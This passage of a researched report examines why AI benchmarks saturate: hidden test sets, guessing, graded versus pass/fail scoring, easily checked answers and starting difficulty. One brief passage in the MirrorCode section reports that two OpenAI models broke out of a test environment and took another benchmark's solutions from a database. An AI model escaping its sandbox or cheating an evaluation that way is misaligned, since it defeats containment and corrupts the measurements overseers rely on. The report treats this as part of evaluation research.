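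Such a check needs a fairly large hidden set. With 2,000 public questions, 500 hidden ones and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is two points, so testers could reliably detect inflation of about six points. With only 100 hidden questions, the standard error doubles to about four points, and even the eight-point drop on the GSM8K copy would be easy to miss.

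To predict how long a benchmark will last, it is more useful to know whether similar tasks are publicly available than whether the test set is private, because developers can train on similar tasks even if the test set never leaks. A private set of ordinary contest problems may saturate about as quickly as a public one. Secrecy could matter more for repairs to unpublished software or for new kinds of puzzles.

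## Answer format and scoring rule

Akhtar and colleagues expected multiple-choice benchmarks to saturate sooner than open-ended ones, where a model produces its own answer, but they found no meaningful difference. Removing the answer options can still lower the best score on a test by more than ten points, which can delay the date it reaches 90%, but lower scores do not necessarily separate the leading models any better. On tasks where one correct solution can be better than another, the scoring rule may matter more than the answer format, because pass/fail grading gives both solutions the same score.

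### What guessing adds to a score

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess, rule out options that look wrong, or sometimes recognise the right answer from the options alone. Akhtar and colleagues gave all three as reasons to expect early saturation.

The effect of guessing is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its observed score $s$, and the share it knows, are then

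$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

With four options, a model that scores 39% can answer about 19% of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 90% can answer about 87%. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA when the test came out. Reaching 90% required a 51-point rise in the score but a 68-point rise in the share of questions answered without guessing.

The guessing floor therefore takes up a quarter of the score scale but has little effect on when scores reach 90%. The table below assumes that the share of known answers rises by two points a month.

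| Number of options | Guessing floor | Share known when the score is 90% | Months saved compared with no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 25% | 87% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 0.6 |
| None | 0% | 90% | 0 |

Item response theory, the statistics of exam questions, treats the floor in a similar way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses its three-parameter model, in which the chance of a right answer is

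$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $c$ is the guessing floor. A higher floor raises the bottom of the curve but doesn't change $\beta$, the ability at which the curve rises fastest.

Lucky guesses also add noise, which makes models harder to tell apart. A four-option test needs about 2.8 times as many questions as an open-ended one to separate two models that can each answer about 19% of the questions without guessing. It needs only 1.4 times as many when the models can answer about 87%. Guessing is a bigger problem for comparing weak models than for comparing the leaders on a nearly saturated test.

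### Options that give the answer away

The real floor for scores can be well above the rate of random guessing. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained model that sees only the options |
|---|---|---|
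| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to recognise as wrong. The extra options lowered the expected score from random guessing by 15 points. Without seeing the questions, the small model still scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and it scored above 90% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

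These results show what is possible with training on similar items, but they don't show what frontier models do. Without that training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can read the question may not use such shortcuts. If 41% were the true floor on MMLU-Pro, a score of 90% would mean knowing 83% of the answers instead of 89%. At two points a month, that would bring the date forward by about three months.

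### The same questions without the options

Asking the same questions with and without answer options measures the effect of format more directly. The table below shows three such comparisons, with the multiple-choice scores also corrected for guessing.

| Questions | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, best score | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, average score | 66% | 55% | 51% |
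| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| Recent news, six models combined | 86.9% | 83.6% | 70% to 71% |

The GPQA Diamond results come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), where a panel of five AI judges graded the free-form answers. Guessing explains most of the drop in the average score, but only three points of the 14-point drop in the best score. Strong models seem to benefit from the answer options in some way besides guessing.

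Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, found one such way. They gave models 670 calculation problems, first as multiple choice with four options and then asking for code that computed the answer. When a model's calculation was far off, it often chose the listed option nearest to its wrong result. After correction for guessing, multiple-choice scores were 20 to 39 points higher than scores for computed answers, even when the researchers accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value. Faulty answer keys explained part of this gap, but 12 to 27 points remained after the researchers removed them.

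Removing the answer options might have extended GPQA Diamond's life considerably under the 90% definition. The multiple-choice version reached 90% in November 2025, after 24 months. Seven months later, the best score in Chen's tests without options was only 77%.

Some of that extra room may not be real, though. Every model in Chen's pool failed the same 12.7% of the free-form questions, and some of these may have no single right answer without the multiple-choice options. When Chandak and colleagues converted GPQA Diamond to free-form, their annotators judged only 126 questions specific enough to be answered on their own. The best model they tested scored 60% on these, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the sampling error was also larger, at 4.4 points compared with 2.8 points for a score of 80% on the full test.

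Removing the options doesn't reliably change the order of the models either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the source of the news results, the ranking stayed the same although scores fell by about 16 points, but Chandak and colleagues saw several models change places. Free-form questions are also not always harder. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult medical cases, compares seven models on six cases in both formats. The format changed whether the model passed in 16 of 42 comparisons, and in ten of these the model passed only the free-form version. Six of those ten came from a single case, so the result is not evidence that free-form questions are generally easier.

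### Comparing closed and open-ended benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues compared the saturation indices of 28 closed benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, with those of 31 open-ended ones. They report no meaningful difference in saturation and describe the two groups as balanced for age (p = 0.40 for the age difference). Elsewhere in the paper, however, they list answer format among the comparisons that age distorts.

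This test is stronger than the one for secrecy, which had only four private benchmarks. With the same assumed standard deviation of 0.35, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 in the index. If the observed difference was close to zero, the data rule out a true difference much larger than 0.18 in either direction. Multiple choice is therefore unlikely to be a dominant cause of saturation, but it could have a moderate effect.

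Guessing alone would have too small an effect to detect. If the leading models know about 92% of the answers, giving an open-ended test four answer options would raise an index of 0.70 to about 0.77. Removing the options mainly lowers all the scores together, so models could reach 90% on multiple-choice tests months earlier than on open-ended ones without any difference in the index.

The open-ended group is also very mixed. It includes MATH-500, where each answer is a short expression that a program can check, as well as programming tests and multi-step agent tasks. The closed benchmarks have different subjects and levels of difficulty. An average over such groups is weak evidence of the effect of removing the options from one particular test. A better study would give the same models many tests, each with and without answer options, and record when each version saturated.

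### Ties under pass/fail grading

Most agent benchmarks have no answer options to guess from, but they still score each attempt as pass or fail. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to see how much this matters. It sorted agents into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier.

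On 1 September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard formed a single tier, with scores spanning 3.6 points. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar clustering in data from July, when the top two agents had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten had solved 285 tasks and none had solved 51, so only the other 164 tasks helped distinguish them.

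Errors in the tests make the order even less reliable. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs, while neighbouring agents in the top ten were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Better tests can identify a leading group: with the stricter tests, the top tier among the leading 30 agents shrank from 23 agents to five. But on this evidence they cannot rank the agents within that group. Dong and colleagues still could not separate any neighbouring pair, and the stricter tests reversed the order of about as many neighbouring pairs as deleting the same share of passes at random.

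SWE-bench Verified may still have been able to separate newer models despite these ties. The top ten models on the public leaderboard scored between 76% and 80%, but Anthropic had already reported 95.5% for a model in June. Dong and colleagues' method usually detects a difference of about six points, so it would probably have put a model about 15 points ahead in its own tier.

### Credit for beating the reference

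Pass/fail grading also gives no credit for exceeding the pass mark. The clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants search for the best solution they can find, such as an efficient delivery route. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass/fail score didn't measure by how much.

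They repeated the comparison on four other benchmarks. SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune ask agents to speed up code, and MLE-bench uses Kaggle machine-learning competitions. The fourth is a set of tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
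|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

Giving credit for beating the reference helped separate the leaders on ALE-Bench and, slightly, on AlgoTune. It didn't help on SWE-fficiency or MLE-bench, where pass/fail scores already separated them. Graded scoring therefore seems to help late in a benchmark's life, once the best models pass most of the tasks. The evidence for this comes mainly from ALE-Bench, which has only 40 tasks, and Dong and colleagues are confident that it separates models into at least two tiers, but not that it separates them into three.

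The usual response to saturation is to make the test harder. Dong and colleagues simulated this on ALE-Bench by requiring models to match the contest winner. That pass mark split the top ten models released after 2025 into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models put the later top ten in one tier. Each pass mark separated models only within a limited range of ability, while a graded score separated the leaders in both groups. The simulation did not include the new tasks that a real new version would have.

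### How the graded score works

Dong and colleagues' score compares an agent's result, $J$, with a baseline, $J_{\text{base}}$, and a strong reference solution, $J_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{score} = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$G$ is 1 if the solution passes a validity check and 0 if it doesn't, so a fast program that gives wrong answers scores 0. If the reference solution makes a program four times as fast, a twofold speedup scores 0.5, a fourfold speedup 1, and a sixteenfold speedup 2. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

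The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling and keeps a few tasks from dominating the average. The top 5% of ALE-Bench tasks supplied 79% of the total with a linear score, compared with 11% with the logarithmic score. The limit of 3 also prevents a single task from counting too much. Without it, one SWE-fficiency task whose reference solution is only 0.1% faster than the baseline would make up a third of the total score. The limit gives the benchmark a new ceiling, though it affected only 4% of ALE-Bench runs. If models start to reach it often, Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the reference with a better one.

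Dong and colleagues tried a similar approach on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. In one task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the query's running time, checks it against a threshold and then discards the measurement. They changed 13 such tests to print the measured quantity and ran four models three times on each, for 156 runs.

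Pass/fail grading could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three passed every run of a portfolio-optimisation task, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's. Including measured quantities such as speedup improved the overall ranking much less. It separated four of the six pairs of models instead of three, and the extra pair could not be separated using passing runs alone.

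Many tasks have nothing to grade beyond whether the answer passes. Dong and colleagues found a suitable quantity to grade beyond that in only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. A repair either fixes the fault or doesn't, so there is nothing more to score unless the builders also decide to reward something like speed.

Testers can still compare the resources agents use to pass. Among six tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run differed by a factor of 7.3. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, remains useful for studying efficiency and reliability after its accuracy has saturated. However, these comparisons don't restore a benchmark's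 ability to rank agents by capability, since a more efficient agent is not necessarily a more capable one.

### Measures without an upper limit

A benchmark that measures speed has no maximum score, so it can't saturate by reaching 100%. It can still stop separating models if they all find the same fast solution, or if the averaging method hides their differences. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean of speedups, which failed tasks influence heavily. This score puts all seven models in one tier, while pass/fail grading of nearly the same tasks gives four tiers.

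METR's time horizon is another measure without a maximum. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It could in principle be a month or a year, but METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail in order to measure it.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons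 of Frontier AI Models* notes that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The lifespan of such a measure therefore depends on its hardest tasks. A benchmark whose longest task takes an expert 30 hours can't reliably distinguish a model with a 60-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon, even though the scale can represent both.

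## Whether easily checked answers shorten a benchmark's life

Verifiability is how easily and reliably a program can check whether an answer is right. A program can confirm a finished Sudoku in a fraction of a second, but judging an essay takes a careful reader. Verifiability could plausibly shorten a benchmark's life, because developers can use an automatic checker to train models as well as to test them. Some checkable benchmarks did saturate quickly, but others are still hard, and there are too few uncheckable benchmarks to tell how much difference the checking makes.

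### Verifiability and answer format

Essays and mathematical proofs are both open-ended, but they are not equally easy to check. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, while a proof in ordinary prose usually needs an expert reader.

Checkers also differ in the information they need. *Rethinking verifiability*, a blog post, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that need privileged information, such as the answer key to a mathematics contest. Even a fast checker that relies on a key will reject right answers wherever the key is wrong.

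### How a checker trains a model

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law". Under this law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make such training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

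The training method is reinforcement learning. A simple version works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, say eight.
2. The checker gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
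4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely.
5. It repeats this for many other problems.

In symbols, the adjustment to the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $a_i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward for the $k$ answers, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to question $q$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

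Easy checking is valuable because nobody has to show the model a correct solution. But if all eight answers are wrong, every $r_i-\bar r$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts include both right and wrong answers is $1-p^k-(1-p)^k$. With eight attempts, this is 99% when $p$ is 50%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. A checker therefore helps most on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

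A checker can also help without any training, because a model that can run tests while it works can find its mistakes and keep correcting them.

To predict that checkable benchmarks saturate first, the argument needs the following premises:

1. Developers can collect many checkable training tasks that resemble the benchmark's items.
2. Reinforcement learning on these tasks improves models faster than the methods available for uncheckable tasks.
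3. The gains carry over to the benchmark, but much less to uncheckable tasks.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open how far the gains from reinforcement learning extend to harder-to-verify tasks, and allows that they may carry over with little loss. If so, training on mathematics and code would also improve models at writing and consulting, and benchmarks with hard-to-check answers might saturate at about the same time as those with easily checked ones.

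### FrontierMath

FrontierMath looks like a good example of the law. Its problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, but their answers are easy to check. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program scores it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 338 problems, and the 43 hardest make up Tier 4.

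Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that as of October 2025, models had solved only 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems (13%) and that GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 (31%). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%, which means it missed only one of about 40 problems.

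Some of the jump may come from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old version. The effect was probably smaller, since a correction can also concern a problem's wording.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, including 28 of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of those 28 problems and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Its progress probably came from getting better at mathematics in general, as the verifier's law would predict.

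Easily checked answers alone don't determine where a model is strong. Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into separate indices for mathematics and software, two fields where programs can check many answers. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The developers' priorities, or the training tasks they collected, may explain the difference.

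### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of them. The model can run the visible tests without limit, so it always has a rough measure of its progress. The builders hide an average of 34% of the tests, which prevents a model from passing by storing a table of expected outputs.

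Such precautions matter because a checker tests only the answer, not how the model got it. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and took the solutions to another benchmark, ExploitGym, from a company's database. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat on MirrorCode, none succeeded.

Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, intended it to be very hard. But he said on the Epoch AI podcast that models could solve many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. In the published results, which Clark quotes, models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% of a perfect score on four more. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

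The benchmark as a whole was not saturated. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives launch scores of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the paper counts Pkl, which has 61,000 lines, as rebuilt. The article and the paper may treat near misses differently, since Epoch AI also counts gotree as rebuilt even though the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests.

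MirrorCode supports the verifier's law less clearly than its early results suggest. Every task has the same kind of checker, but all the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, while most attempts at the largest programs failed, so size and complexity must explain the difference within this benchmark. Epoch AI also estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. This implies a fast gain of roughly two points a month, but scores on GPQA Diamond rose at least as fast.

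Contamination is another possible explanation, because the original programs are open source, but memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had apparently seen.

Other benchmarks with easily checked answers also differ widely in how much progress models have made on them. On ARC-AGI-3, where a program scores the games, the best score with the standard setup rose from 0.5% at launch to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* also have verifiable outcomes, but the leading model passes only 45.9% of them. The top five models are within five tasks of each other, so this benchmark is closer to stagnation than to saturation.

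### Tests graded by people or by models

If easily checked answers shorten a benchmark's life, benchmarks that need a human or AI judge should last longer, but the evidence is mixed. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of self-contained office tasks, uses human graders, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described it in May 2026 as close to saturated. Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, also uses human graders but was far from saturation. Its tasks are real freelance projects, mostly with multimedia output, and the graders decide whether the customer would probably accept the result.

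Many of the failures on Remote Labor Index were obvious, so grading noise can't explain the low scores. In one example, the model had to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. The need for visual output may explain the scores better than the method of grading does.

A closer comparison is First Proof, a mathematics benchmark in which AI systems try to prove recent research results and experts grade the proofs. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten problems right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). By October, a system called ProofCouncil got nine of ten on a new set of problems (First Proof, 2026). Its base model, GPT-6 Astra, got seven on its own.

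A human-graded test in a field with plenty of checkable training problems therefore came close to its ceiling only about a month after Tier 4 did. With ten problems per batch, a difference of two or three problems could be due to chance. Still, the result seems to fit gains spreading from checkable mathematics to prose proofs better than it fits human grading prolonging a test's life.

First Proof also contains some evidence for the law. The reviewers judged that seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct but that only four cited earlier work adequately. They also found the exposition weak, even in ProofCouncil's solutions. Models seem to have improved more at correctness, which is easier to reward, than at clear writing. The comparison is rough because the reviewers may not have been equally strict about each quality.

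A noisy judge can also make a benchmark seem to last longer. Suppose a judge gets a share $e$ of its verdicts wrong, for right and wrong answers alike. A model with a true score of $p$ then has an expected score of

$$s = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

The table shows the effect on the 90% threshold and on a four-point gap between two models.

| Judge's error rate | True score needed for an expected 90% | Expected gap for a true gap of 4 points |
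|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 4.0 points |
| 5% | 94% | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 100% | 3.2 points |
| 15% | Out of reach | 2.8 points |

If a judge errs 15% of the time, the benchmark lasts indefinitely by the 90% definition but is worse at separating models. An unsaturated score on a judged benchmark is only informative if the builders also measure how often the judges are wrong.

### Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

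Some problems have never been solved, although a solution would be easy to check. In January 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It expanded the collection to 50 problems in July. Each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution.

One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill the grid.

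A model almost never solves such a problem, so it can learn almost nothing directly from the verifier. Progress has to come from training on other problems, or from long searches in which the model uses the checks to improve its attempts. AI has still made progress. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI later added a "human + AI" label to *FrontierMath*, because people had solved several problems by directing AI in ways that made the credit hard to divide.

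Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, so there is no overall percentage to compare with other benchmarks. Even if there were one, a model might never reach 90%, because Epoch AI guesses in *About FrontierMath* that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are not solvable.

The verifier's law is hard to disprove because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If AI fails at a task for a long time, a defender can always say that the task may be impossible. Wei more boldly predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years", but this is still too vague for a benchmark builder to know whether to expect a lifespan of one year or five.

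The verifiers are not always reliable either. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might miss correct solutions. For some other problems, passing the check is strong evidence but not proof. *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026), from the newsletter High Learning Rate, reports that Epoch AI marked a problem about Galois groups as solved only after two mathematicians had written a full proof.

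Lean avoids most of this uncertainty. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asked models to prove or disprove each of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had just scored 98% on Tier 4, solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Both tests have automatic checkers, so the gap between its two scores must come mainly from difficulty.

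A low score did not guarantee a long life, though. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, including many of the 68, as Epoch AI notes on the benchmark's page. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, so a much larger budget is probably not the main reason for the improvement. These solutions don't count towards the benchmark's scores, but they could contaminate it for later models.

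Only 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. The model had evidently learned to write valid proofs in prose too. This is further evidence against the premise that gains are limited to easily checked tasks.

### The comparison that would settle it

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that others would struggle to become popular. This undermines the evidence, because most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if ease of verification made no difference. For example, if 95 of 100 popular benchmarks were easy to verify and 60% of each kind had been solved, 57 of the 60 solved benchmarks would be easy to verify.

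The effort of grading also distorts the dates. Testers can run an automatic benchmark on the day a model comes out, while First Proof had to gather 30 reviewers for two days. A human-graded benchmark may therefore seem to last longer only because nobody has tested the latest models on it.

Akhtar and colleagues' comparison of closed and open answers doesn't show whether easily checked answers shorten a benchmark's life, because some of their open-ended tests also have automatic checkers. A better study would start with every benchmark published in certain years. Two people would rate each benchmark on Wei's conditions without knowing its later scores. The researchers would then compare the lifespans of benchmarks with similar subjects and starting scores. They would also have to run the same models on each benchmark at the same times.

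The shortage of uncheckable benchmarks would make this study large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of benchmarks that must saturate during the study is roughly

$$d = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{q(1-q)(\ln h)^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of uncheckable benchmarks and $h$ is how many times faster the checkable ones saturate. If they saturate twice as fast, the study needs about 65 saturated benchmarks when half the sample is uncheckable, but about 180 when only a tenth is.

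A cheaper option is to give each new model a fixed set of theorems and ask for every proof both in prose, for experts to grade, and in Lean. The theorems would be equally deep in both versions, although writing in Lean is a separate skill. If the Lean scores started lower but reached 90% first, that would be good evidence that easy checking speeds up saturation.

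## Starting difficulty, spread of difficulty and who wrote the questions

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, although programs check the answers to both. Differences in difficulty this large must affect how long a benchmark lasts. Under a simple model of benchmark scores, a benchmark that starts at 1% lasts about a year longer than one that starts at 10%, and a mix of easy and hard items lasts longer than a set of equally difficult items. But the prediction depends on the first score, which builders can make misleadingly low by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. Weak evidence also suggests that expert-written questions last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the difference may come from starting difficulty.

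### From a first score to a lifespan

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The model's score is then

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability grows. The approach resembles item response theory, but it uses a model's total score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

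Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha(C-D)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about 2.2 at 90%. If capability grows by $g$ a year, the log-odds grow by $r = \alpha g$ a year. A score of 90% corresponds to log-odds of $\ln 9$, so a benchmark whose best first score is $s_0$ reaches 90% after

$$T = \frac{\ln 9 - \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}}{r}$$

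The table below uses growth of 2.2 log-odds a year.

| First score | Log-odds | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 4.1 |

Once the first score is low, making it ten times lower adds only about one more year.

### How fast scores climb on real benchmarks

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The units are arbitrary, because the researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, models' scores on a benchmark rise by 2.2 log-odds a year if its slope is 4.

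The paper charts the other benchmarks' difficulties but doesn't list their slopes. Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Capabilities Index and publishes the data behind three of the curves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so 0.55 of the paper's units is about 13 points on the index. The table below gives rough slopes and difficulties, estimated by averaging the scores of models with similar index values.

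| Benchmark | Index value for a score of 50% | Log-odds gained per index point | Log-odds gained per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 109 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | About 138 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | About 156 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The FrontierMath row is the least certain because no model in these data scored above 27%. Ho and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

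Growth of 2.2 a year is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the slope alone can halve a benchmark's life or nearly double it. The best score on GPQA Diamond, corrected for guessing, rose by about 1.8 log-odds a year between November 2023 and November 2025, which also fits fairly well.

Capability may now be growing faster. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index value of 166. GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, was 16 points lower, so the increase was about 15 points a year. At that pace, the lifespans in the table would be about an eighth shorter.

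### Mixing easy and hard items

Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the items vary in difficulty. If all the items are equally hard, models start solving them at about the same time and the score rises quickly, but if some are much harder than others, models solve the easy ones first and the score rises gradually.

Suppose the log-odds of solving any single item rise by 2.2 a year, and item difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\tau$ log-odds. The benchmark's average score still follows roughly a logistic curve, but with the slope divided by

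$$\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{\tau}{1.7}\right)^2}$$

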